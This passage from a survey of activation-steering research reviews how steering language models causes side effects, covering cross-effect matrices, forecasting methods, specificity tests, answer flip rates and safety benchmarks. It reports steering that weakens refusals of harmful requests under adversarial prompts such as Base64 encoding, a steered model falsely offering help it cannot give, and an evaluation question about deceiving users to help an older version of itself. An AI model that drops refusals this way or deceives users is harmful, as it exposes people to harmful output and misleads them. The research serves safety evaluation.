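Testing only in English would have made steering look safer than it was. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the concept usually appeared about as strongly as in English, but the loss of relevance grew for 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, and the loss of fluency grew for nine. With the plain average difference method, the loss of relevance rose from 0.265 to 0.606.

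To compare the methods, the researchers averaged the losses on all eleven side-effect measures, including general knowledge, mathematics, bias, refusals, relevance and fluency. On both models, no activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects. At its chosen setting, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges, respectively.

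An average like this depends on how much weight each measure gets, so the researchers tried a million random sets of weights. When the weights were drawn evenly from all possible combinations, more than 99.8% of draws on each model produced no method that beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When the weights favoured only a few measures, the figure dropped to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. A developer who cares about one measure might therefore still prefer steering. So might one who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can give, because steering strength can be increased.

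### More ambiguity and more contradiction

Adarsh and colleagues tested 15 finer features of discourse in text from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The models answered questions from 11 datasets, each question having two opposing answers, such as taking a million dollars today or a billion in a year. Of the 495 tests, 424 were significant.

Ambiguity increased significantly in 94% of the tests, contradiction in 91%, and metaphor use in 76%. Formality fell in 46% and rose in 30%, while the use of evidence fell in 49% and rose in 33%. Reasoning became deeper in Qwen but shallower in Llama and Gemma.

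The number of significant tests is a poor measure of how large the changes were. Many datasets had 1,000 questions, each answered at eight steering strengths, so even a tiny average shift would be significant. Ambiguity and contradiction have better evidence of a real and consistent change. On a scale where 0 means that pairs moved equally in both directions and 1 means that all of them moved the same way, the average was about 0.80 for ambiguity and 0.75 for contradiction. Steering made these faults more common, but most pairs showed no ambiguity or contradiction in either text.

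Some steered answers read almost normally. Asked whether it would deceive users to help an older version of itself, the unsteered Llama model clearly refused. The steered model wrote "I must choose option (B) Yes is not correct in this case", which could be a refusal or a muddled agreement. Qwen used much the same words with and without steering to reject the claim that only total happiness matters, but only the unsteered answer named Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill as supporters of the view. A check of the verdict would have missed this difference.

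The feature labels can make a change look smaller than it was. When a user asked for a thermostat to be set to 76 degrees, the unsteered Qwen model said it couldn't. The steered model began "I can help you with that!" and said two sentences later that it could not control the thermostat. The judge's explanation for this pair was that the steered answer was more open to discussion, but the false offer is surely the bigger change for the user.

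Perplexity predicted these changes poorly. Its rank correlation with the feature scores never exceeded 0.38, the value for how much context Qwen's answers gave. Noise in the scores probably lowers the correlations somewhat, because the judge used a coarse three-point scale and agreed only moderately with a human rater. Even so, a perplexity limit would miss most of these changes.

These results may not conflict with Braun and colleagues' finding that most unrelated properties stayed the same, because the two studies measured different things. Braun and colleagues used four broad scores on summaries, where the source text limits what the model can write. Adarsh and colleagues used 15 finer features on short answers to opinion questions, where steering often reversed the answer. A model that switches from refusing a request to accepting it has to give different reasons, and may well use different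 vocabulary and tone, so some of the shifts counted as unintended are probably consequences of the intended one. That explanation works less well for ambiguity and contradiction, because a model can reverse its answer and still be clear and consistent.

It is also unclear how much of the change comes from mixed directions. Adarsh and colleagues built a vector for each feature and compared it with the vectors for the steered behaviours. In the middle layers, where they applied the steering, the two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles on average (cosine close to zero). They overlapped more in later layers. This suggests that the mixing happens partly as later layers process the altered activations. If so, cleaner example pairs would not remove all of it. However, each average covered all the features for one behaviour, so positive and negative overlaps could have cancelled out.

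### Correcting the direction

A developer can try to clean up a steering vector before using it. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) matched each activation from the positive examples with the most similar one from the negative examples and took the difference. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to rewrite each difference as a sum of a few recurring directions. They steered with one direction at a time and had a language model describe how the answers changed. A vector built from unsafe and safe answers contained directions related to refusing, which makes sense if many of the safe answers were refusals. Removing those directions changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The method depends on someone recognising which directions are unwanted, and some of them may be noise.

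Adarsh and colleagues left the steering vector alone and added a second one to undo a particular side effect. For each feature, they took unsteered answers that the judge had scored 2 and others that it had scored 0, and subtracted the average activation of the second group from that of the first. If *v*_b is the vector for the behaviour and *v*_d the one for the feature, the corrected activation is

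$$h' = h + \alpha v_b + s\,k\lvert\alpha\rvert\, v_d$$

where *s* is +1 to bring back a feature that steering removed and −1 to remove one that it introduced. The number *k* sets the size of the correction, which grows with the steering strength and disappears when there is no steering. They also tried adding *v*_d at a different layer, or only the part of it at right angles to *v*_b. All three versions worked about equally well.

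The correction brought the feature back to its unsteered score in 78% of cases. Removing something that steering had added was easier (83%) than restoring something lost (74%). Evaluative language was the easiest feature to correct, at 93%. Repetition was the hardest, at 48%, perhaps because its vector had to come from steered text, as too few unsteered answers were repetitive. The model kept its preference between the two options in about 93% of the successful corrections. The main exception was adding formality to Qwen's answers, where the preference stayed the same in only 61%.

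The 78% figure is optimistic for several reasons. The researchers attempted a correction only where steering had moved a feature from one end of the scale to the other, and a developer would first have to find such cases. For each answer, they raised *k* step by step and stopped as soon as the judge's score was right, so they chose the strength after seeing the result. For each combination of model, feature and direction, they reported the best of the three versions. They corrected only six of the 15 features, one at a time, and the six did not include ambiguity or contradiction.

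One person read 484 of the successful corrections and found 74% free of obvious defects. The most common defect was repetition, which appeared in 16%. If that sample is representative, about 58% of attempted corrections (0.78 × 0.74) were both successful and free of obvious defects.

A correction can also restore the score without restoring the original content. In one example, the model was asked whether it would accept a ten-dollar bill to stop two people arguing over it. The unsteered Qwen model declined and gave its reasons, while the steered model accepted without giving any. After the correction for reasoning depth, the steered model still accepted, but it gave as much reasoning as the unsteered model, explaining that taking the money could end the dispute.

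This is expected when the steered choice is meant to stay. The correction for technical vocabulary changed more in another case, about using force against violent people. The unsteered answer mentioned proportionality and human rights, and the steered one used plainer language. The corrected answer was technical again, but it used the terms "realism in international relations" and "preemptive strikes", which were not in the unsteered answer. The judge counted it as a success because it was scoring the amount of terminology. A claim-by-claim comparison with the unsteered answer would have flagged the new material.

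## Effects of steering on behaviours it was not aimed at

Steering can change what a model is willing to do as well as how its answers read. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure this. The researchers turned 29 features (directions that a sparse autoencoder had found inside Claude 3 Sonnet) up and down, one at a time, while the model answered multiple-choice questions. At moderate strengths, steering barely changed MMLU accuracy, but it did change other answers. Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the feature for immigration changed it by only 3.9 points. Anthropic concluded that the effect of turning up a feature can't be reliably predicted from the texts that activate it.

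That study covered a tiny fraction of the model's features and used only five evaluations. Later researchers have measured many more behaviours at once, mostly in small open-weight models.

### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours, from asking clarifying questions to refusing borderline requests, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They built a steering direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts and kept the directions that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They steered with each direction in turn and used a judge model to score the answers for all 67 behaviours. The result is a table, the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

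Each cell holds the average slope, over *P* prompts *p*, of the judge's scores *s* for behaviour *j* against the steering strength α for behaviour *i*:

$$\hat\beta_{ijp}=\frac{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)\,s_{jp}}{\sum(\alpha-\bar\alpha)^2},\qquad M_{ij}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\hat\beta_{ijp}$$

The sums run over the 20 answers to each prompt, and *P* is normally 96. Steering can be stronger along some directions than others before the text degenerates, so the researchers multiplied each slope by the width of that direction's usable range. For example, if the strength runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and the average empathy score rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4, the slope is 10 points per unit of strength, the width is 0.04, and the effect is 0.4 points on the four-point scale.

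Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the median leaves out every pair without a significant effect, and the design could rarely detect effects smaller than 0.10 to 0.12. Even so, that detection limit is about 15 times the figure for random directions. Almost all the answers came from steering strengths that raised perplexity by no more than 20%, so they would have passed a perplexity check with that threshold.

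These are five of the strongest effects in Gemma 3 4B:

| Steered behaviour | Behaviour that also changed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security precautions to code | Initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for novices | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchiness of advertising copy | −0.89 |

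Some of these effects are unsurprising. The judge's definition of initiative is volunteering things the user didn't ask for, which includes unrequested security precautions. To see whether overlapping definitions explained the matrix, the researchers looked at pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in ordinary answers. These pairs made up 12% to 17% of the significant effects, about the same as their share of all pairs, so such built-in conflicts don't account for the result.

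### One pattern behind many side effects

A single dimension explains about 64% of the variation in the matrix. It ranges from giving only a brief answer to volunteering suggestions, giving examples and explaining the background. Steering towards many different behaviours moves the model along this dimension.

The participation ratio estimates how many separate patterns a matrix contains. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the sizes of its patterns, the ratio is

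$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\sigma_k^2\right)^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^4}$$

After putting all the measured behaviours on the same scale, Ong and colleagues found ratios between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffled the entries. Five patterns of equal size would give a ratio of 5, and a single pattern would give 1.

The pattern remained after the researchers corrected the scores for answer length, which accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so it isn't just a result of the judge giving long answers higher scores. Similar scoring instructions alone don't explain it either, because the largest pattern in unsteered answers explained only about 9% to 10% of the variation.

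A developer could therefore catch many side effects by checking whether answers have become more or less elaborate. This check would miss many others, because roughly half of the significant effects, including much of the effect on safety behaviours in the two Gemma models, were mostly independent of the main pattern.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes something similar in a larger model that could use tools. All five steering vectors, including those for persistence and caution about risk, mainly made the model act more on its own and defer less to the user. Steering for persistence moved the measure of persistence by 0.52 standard deviations and the measure of autonomy by 1.29. The vectors still differed in how they changed the model's use of tools. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. Steering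 towards autonomy shifted it mostly to running code and searching the web, while steering towards tool use made 88% of its calls web searches.

Fine-tuning can link two behaviours, so that steering a model towards one also produces the other. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour never produced a second one, at any layer or strength tested, until fine-tuning had linked the two. A developer who fine-tunes a model after measuring the side effects of steering it may therefore have to measure them again.

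### Why similar directions are a poor guide

One shortcut for predicting side effects is to compare steering directions before using them. If the directions for politeness and agreement have a high cosine similarity, steering towards politeness should also make the model more agreeable, and if they are at right angles, it should have little effect on agreement. Researchers have used this method to check for damage to refusals.

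Ong and colleagues found that two behaviours can affect each other in opposite ways, depending on which one is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has more claims to be unsure about, while a model that keeps admitting doubt stops sooner. The cosine between two directions, like any symmetric measure, is the same in either order, so it predicts the same sign for both effects and gets one wrong in cases like this. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. In a stricter test, nearly all of these reversals held up on the two Gemma models, as did 46 of 53 on Qwen.

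Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on behaviours held out from the fit, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Opposite signs can't fully explain these low figures, since about three-quarters or more of the two-way pairs had matching signs. Comparing two directions at one layer also doesn't account for what later layers do with the change. In all three models, similarity to the refusal direction correlated slightly negatively with the measured effect on refusals, so low similarity is not evidence that steering is safe.

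### Forecasting side effects

To predict side effects without steering the model, Ong and colleagues used ordinary answers and the activations behind them.

1. For each behaviour *j*, they trained a linear probe *r*ⱼ, a set of weights that predicts the judge's score from the activation at a later layer.
2. They fitted a linear map *W* that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the layer where steering would act.
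3. To forecast the effect of steering behaviour *i*, they applied the map to its direction *v*ᵢ and took the dot product with the probe:

$$\hat M_{ij}=\langle Wv_i,\,r_j\rangle$$

A positive result predicts an increase in behaviour *j*, and a negative one predicts a decrease. The steered behaviour enters as a direction and the other as a probe, so swapping them can change the sign. In a two-dimensional example that leaves out *W*, let the directions be *v*_A = (1, 0) and *v*_B = (0, 1), and the probes *r*_A = (1, −0.3) and *r*_B = (0.4, 1). The predicted effect of steering A on B is then +0.4, and that of steering B on A is −0.3, although the cosine between the two directions is zero.

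The researchers tested the forecasts on behaviours whose measured effects they had held out. They flagged the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects, and the forecast had the right sign in 68% to 78% of these, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Plain cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of the cases it flagged, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

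The evidence that the forecaster can rank side effects is better. For a newly steered behaviour, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. These figures cover only behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. With all 67 behaviours included, the forecaster's correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. The forecaster can also make predictions for behaviours that have no working steering direction.

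The forecaster is weaker at finding the largest effects. It flagged only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects, although it predicted the correct sign for at least 90% of those it flagged. The size of an effect depends mostly on which behaviour is measured, because some behaviours shift regardless of the steering direction. Picking the five behaviours that had moved most under other steering directions worked better. Of those picks, 42% to 54% were among the largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% of the forecaster's top five.

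That simpler method needs an existing matrix of measurements, which took about 128,000 answers per model to produce. The forecaster needed at most about 2,000 answers, all unsteered. A developer could use the forecaster to decide which behaviours to test first, but it misses too many large effects to replace the tests.

### Harder controls than a random direction

A steering vector that outperforms a random direction has a particular effect, but not necessarily the one its label suggests. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes a stricter test. The evaluator builds two vectors from instructions that differ only in the ethical framework they name, and scores every response for both frameworks. A vector is specific if it raises the score for its own framework more than the rival vector does. The paper found that the vectors for competing frameworks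 were interchangeable.

Simple geometry shows how this can happen. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of *c*, half the distance between them, relative to their length, is

$$\rho=\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

When effects are roughly proportional to steering strength, the measured specificity is a fraction of what one would get by steering purely along the difference between the frameworks. If the two frameworks' vectors have a cosine of 0.9, that fraction is 0.22, because most of what each vector adds is common to both. The common part might be something like a general tendency to moralise.

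*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested directions meant to make a model perform a particular task, and the choice of control mattered just as much. In a Llama model, the right direction had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four others of equal length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right direction scored 0.54, but three other structured directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A random direction scored 0.18, so an evaluator who used it as the only control would have concluded that the effect was specific to the right direction.

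### Three kinds of specificity

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviours closely related to the target, just as an edit to what a model says about the Prime Minister should not change what it says about the Chancellor. Robust specificity means it keeps those related behaviours when the inputs change, for example when someone tries to mislead it.

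They applied these definitions to two uses of steering. The first was meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. The second was meant to make models follow a supplied document when it contradicts what they learned in training.

| What should stay the same | Fewer needless refusals | Closer reliance on documents |
|---|---|---|
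| General | Fluency, general knowledge and mathematics | Fluency, general knowledge and mathematics |
| Control | Refusing harmful requests | Answering from memory when there is no document |
| Robust | Refusing harmful requests under adversarial prompts | Answering from memory when the document is irrelevant or misleading |

Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included tests of general specificity, two included at least a partial test of control specificity, and none included a test of robust specificity.

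The researchers then tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Steering usually made the models answer more of the harmless requests. The models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused most ordinary harmful requests, with some exceptions. But under adversarial prompts, refusal weakened in all 20 combinations of model and method. This happened even though the researchers had tried to protect correct refusals, either by including examples of them when building the steering vectors or by designing the method to protect them in some other way.

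Their explanation is that adversarial prompts disguise harmful requests, so the model represents them much like harmless ones. They compared activations in one layer of the Qwen model and found that disguised requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plainly harmful ones did. If so, a vector that pushes the model to answer harmless requests would also affect the disguised ones. The comparison used only the two main dimensions of the activations, so it supports this explanation but does not prove it.

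The second use shows that the problem can also arise without a deliberate attack. Suppose a user asks who runs one company and supplies an article about another. A model steered to rely on documents may take the name from the article, even if it would have answered correctly without it. Goyal and Daumé found this kind of failure more often after steering, while accuracy without a document held up. In ordinary use, a search tool could easily supply the wrong article.

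Even general specificity depends on the choice of tests. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) steered models towards one task and tested them on 11. Performance hardly dropped on broad tasks, such as following everyday instructions, but it dropped considerably more on some narrow tasks.

### Side effects across safety measures

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested how steering one aspect of safety affects others. They grouped 17 datasets into seven perspectives: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours such as flattery, reasoning, honesty about facts and opinions, and moral and political judgment. They applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, to make the models comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias.

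Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, covers the datasets outside the target perspective. If *y*_d is the score on dataset *d* before steering, *y*′_d the score afterwards, and *D* the number of datasets, then

$$\text{Entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_d\left(y'_d-y_d\right)^2}$$

Squaring the changes stops them from cancelling out. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10. The measure also counts improvements as side effects. For instance, one method of weakening refusals made two of the models less likely to distort an opinion when rephrasing it.

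Social behaviours and moral or political judgment shifted most, whichever perspective was the target. The largest average entanglement for a perspective was more than 10 points in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5 in the other two models. In the worst case, however, a social behaviour worsened by 76%. Reasoning scores, all from multiple-choice tests, changed by less than 2 points on average.

The direction of a side effect could also differ between models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma 2 2B towards left-leaning answers and Llama towards right-leaning ones. The later conference version of *SteeringSafety*, which covers nine perspectives and 18 datasets, reports extremes of 19% to the left and 21% to the right. Test results for political side effects in one model are therefore weak evidence about another.

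Siu and colleagues normally rejected steering directions that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement (side effects on behaviours that weren't the target) often more than doubled. They also tried conditional steering, which acts only on prompts that resemble the target. Compared with unfiltered steering, this reduced side effects when the target was harmfulness or hallucination, but worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions looked too much like ordinary prompts. Conditional steering still had side effects in some hallucination tests. When the researchers used it to stop Llama from contradicting its source text, the model became more willing to comply with harmful requests and more openly biased.

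### When a bias score hides the side effect

An aggregate score can improve for the wrong reason. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. In models that had only been pretrained, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype, and aggregate scores hid the difference.

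These invented figures show how that can happen. The score is the share of outputs that go against the stereotype.

| | Stereotyped | Against the stereotype | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Steering that works | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Steering that misses its target | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Both kinds of steering raise the score from 40% to 50%, but the last row has as many stereotyped outputs as before steering. Reporting all three shares would reveal the problem. Raedler and colleagues offer an unconfirmed hypothesis that fine-tuning compresses a model's activations into fewer directions, so that steering against stereotypes also changes unrelated behaviour.

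A single score that combines several kinds of bias can hide a change in one of them. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied bias-reduction techniques to one kind of bias at a time and found that others could get worse. Its test set has 976 examples about race but only 78 about religion, so a change in religious bias would barely affect an average over all examples. Reporting religion separately avoids this problem, but the result is noisy, because a rate near 50% measured on 78 examples has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

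## Weakened reasoning and lost accuracy

A model can write an orderly argument whose conclusion doesn't follow. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an unsteered model had to decide whether two premises, that all cows are mammals and that some mammals are not birds, prove that no birds are cows. They don't, but the model used the outside fact that birds aren't mammals and called the argument "a classic example of a valid deductive argument".

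Steering can cause similar failures. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) steered models while they wrote multiple-choice questions. One steered model kept the layout of a trigonometry question, but the answer options didn't fit the equation and the model marked a wrong answer as correct.

Developers usually check whether an intervention has weakened a model's reasoning or accuracy by comparing its average accuracy on a benchmark before and after. That average can stay the same even when many individual answers change.

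### Counting the answers that changed

Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly both before and after an intervention. If 10 answers are newly wrong and 10 are newly right, accuracy hasn't changed, but 20% of the answers have flipped. With *L* answers lost, *G* gained and *N* questions,

$$\text{net change}=\frac{G-L}{N},\qquad \text{flip rate}=\frac{G+L}{N}$$

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a study of prompt editing, uses the same two quantities as plain counts and calls the second one churn.

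The gains don't necessarily make up for the losses. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowing one US president doesn't compensate for forgetting another.

A significance test may not help either. *FinExam-10K* (2026) uses the exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions that flipped between right and wrong to test whether losses and gains are too uneven to be chance. The p-value is 0.04 for 15 losses and 5 gains. Because the test is for net change, the p-value is 1 whenever losses and gains are equal, whether there are 10 of each or 40.

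Some researchers report only the losses, as the negative flip rate. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined this for image classifiers as the number of newly wrong answers divided by the number of all answers, which is 10% in the example. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of answers that were right before, which gives 14%. Both papers call the result the negative flip rate, so readers need to check the denominator.

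Some flips happen by chance. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer to a four-option question, an accuracy of 70% on 100 questions means that it knows 60 answers and guesses at 40, getting 10 right. If it guesses afresh at the same 40 questions after the intervention, about 7.5 of the 10 correct guesses become wrong and about 7.5 of the 30 wrong ones become right. Chance could therefore explain 15 of the 20 flips. Harmon and colleagues propose a correction, but in this example it would subtract only 3 flips in each direction, because it multiplies the 10 correct guesses by the model's overall error rate of 30% instead of the 75% error rate of a guess.

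Measuring how many answers flip by chance is safer than calculating it. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reran an unaltered model with different batch sizes and question orders to see how many answers changed. When answers are sampled randomly, comparing two baseline samples, as described earlier, serves the same purpose.

### Why losses and gains can balance

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced this use of flips to test language models compressed by lowering the precision of their weights or removing some weights. Six ways of lowering precision changed accuracy by at most 2% on seven tasks, but all except one flipped many answers, up to 13.6%. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) traces a similar, earlier measure for an older kind of language model to a 2021 paper, which called it label loyalty.

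The losses and gains were roughly equal, which is odd. A random disturbance should do more harm than good, because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three options a wrong answer can change to is right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average gap was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. One method of 4-bit compression changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones, and a changed wrong answer typically has a better than one-in-three chance of becoming right.

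This explanation assumes that the disturbance behaves like noise. But steering pushes every answer in a chosen direction, so its losses and gains in accuracy don't have to balance, and an evaluator has to count both.

Counting flips requires an answer key. Without one, an evaluator can compare the two models' probabilities for the next token on the same text. Total variation, one way to make that comparison, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Felicio measured the average total variation in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of tokens for which the model's top choice changed was typically about 1.05 times that average. Felicio didn't test steering, though, and a changed token doesn't always change the answer.

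### Flips after safety training

In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of negative flips to preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. Their data included examples about harmlessness and safety. They counted a negative flip when a judge rated the new reply below the old one, because open-ended replies have no answer key.

On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, one training method made 56.0% of replies better and 24.1% worse, according to GPT-4 Turbo's ratings. On a Chinese dataset about responsibility and safety, another method made 53.6% of replies worse and only 28.7% better. Zhu and colleagues then added a penalty that pulled the model back towards its old behaviour only where it was getting worse. On the Chinese dataset, this cut the share of worse replies to 28.0%. Some of these changes are probably noise in the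 judging, since two equally good replies can get different ratings.

Later papers also apply the measure to related interventions. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) lets an already trained model decline unanswerable questions, with a threshold chosen to limit the loss of previously correct answers. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports flips in both directions for steered models.

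Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers would flip after ordinary updates to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without using an answer key. They tested signals such as low confidence and changes in token probabilities, but no signal worked best for every task or every update.

### Lower exam scores after feature steering

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, a tool that turns a plain request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's sparse-autoencoder features. They used 14 requests, some harmless and some relevant to safety, such as being persuasive or misleading. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and had to write out their reasoning first. GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of that reasoning from 1 to 5.

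| | Unsteered | Request in the prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The paper's headline figures, which show accuracy falling from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, compare Auto Steer with prompting. Compared with the unsteered models, accuracy fell by 17.8 and 12.1 percentage points. The flip rates must have been at least 17.8% and 12.1%, because the net loss of correct answers can't exceed the number of flips.

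Most of the smaller model's steered answers were muddled enough for a reader to notice. The larger model is more worrying because its accuracy fell by 12 points even though its median coherence stayed around 4, which means "mostly coherent" on the rubric.

Coherence only weakly predicted whether an individual answer was right. The correlation was about 0.30 for both models, so coherence accounted for about 9% of the variation in correctness. Even answers with the top coherence score were wrong 10% to 30% of the time, although some would have been wrong without steering too.

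The loss of accuracy varied widely between requested behaviours. Steering the smaller model to be educational and accessible reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of guessing, while steering it to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%. Prompting for the same 14 behaviours didn't lower average accuracy, so the requests themselves didn't cause the loss. But prompting also changed the behaviour less.

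Part of the lost accuracy may be a formatting problem. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked a properly marked answer, which happened mostly in incoherent responses. They also tested only the tool's default strength, and a weaker setting might have done much less harm. Anthropic's earlier study of feature steering found little change in MMLU accuracy at moderate strengths, and Siu and colleagues found changes of less than 2 points in reasoning scores with other steering methods.

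### Better logic but worse factual answers

Maraia and colleagues wanted to correct the kind of mistake in the cow example, where a model judges an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. They paired ordinary arguments, such as one about flowers and water, with abstract versions about X and Y. They then trained small networks to predict, from a model's activation *a* on the ordinary argument, the activation *â* it would have on an abstract one. During steering, they blended the two at each token *t*:

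$$a'_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,a_t+\alpha_t\,\hat a$$

The steering strength αₜ rises steadily from zero at the start of the argument to a maximum at its end. The main score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the bias, where the bias is the gap in accuracy between arguments where the conclusion's plausibility matches the argument's validity and arguments where the two conflict. For example, a model with 80% accuracy and a 25-point gap scores 60. Across six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, steering raised the average score in English from 58.1 to 97.0.

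At the strengths chosen for this task, perplexity on ordinary web text rose by no more than 5%. Maraia and colleagues concluded that the method corrects reasoning without altering the models' ability to generate text. But in their tests on a multilingual version of MMLU, steering reduced accuracy more on factual subjects, such as geography, biology and world history, than on formal ones, such as abstract algebra and formal logic.

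Maraia and colleagues expected this, because the method deliberately suppresses what the words refer to. They suggest turning steering down or off for factual tasks. That is hard when a question needs both facts and logic. For example, to work out whether someone with a penicillin allergy can take amoxicillin, a model has to know that amoxicillin is a penicillin and apply a general rule about penicillins.

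### Separate tests for control, ability and robustness

If a single score combines control with general ability, a large gain in control can hide a loss of ability. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, judge them separately. They choose one steering strength for each method on a separate set of questions and keep it fixed. The method then faces three pass-or-fail gates:

- **Control:** steering must produce the target behaviour reliably on ordinary prompts.
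- **Retained ability:** accuracy on four general benchmarks, including MMLU, must not fall too far.
- **Robustness:** steering must keep enough of its effect under the most damaging of several changes to the prompt, such as an added role or a request encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols.

The results cover two steering methods on refusal questions, with four models each. None of the eight combinations passed the control gate, which requires several conditions to be met at once. Contrastive Activation Addition passed the ability gate on all four models, while Inference-Time Intervention failed it on all four. On Llama 2 7B, Inference-Time Intervention raised accuracy on the refusal questions from 66% to 82% but failed all three gates, so reporting only that gain would have been misleading.

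A weakness of the robustness gate is that it can pass a model that ends with a lower probability of the target answer than a model it fails. The gate divides the probability under the altered prompt by the probability under the ordinary one, so a low starting probability makes it easier to pass. With Contrastive Activation Addition and Base64 prompts, the probability fell from 0.77 to 0.51 on Llama 2 7B, which failed with a ratio of 0.66. On Gemma 7B it fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and Gemma passed with a ratio of 0.83.

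The ability gate measures only the net change in accuracy, so it would pass a model whose losses and gains cancelled out. All the tests are also multiple choice.

### Does safety training weaken reasoning models?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Teaching a model to do this can make it more likely to answer harmful questions, so developers may follow it with safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how this safety training affects reasoning accuracy.

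Researchers fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, using two versions of the data. DirectRefusal gave a short, fixed piece of reasoning and then a refusal, while SafeChain gave long reasoning before the response.

| | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
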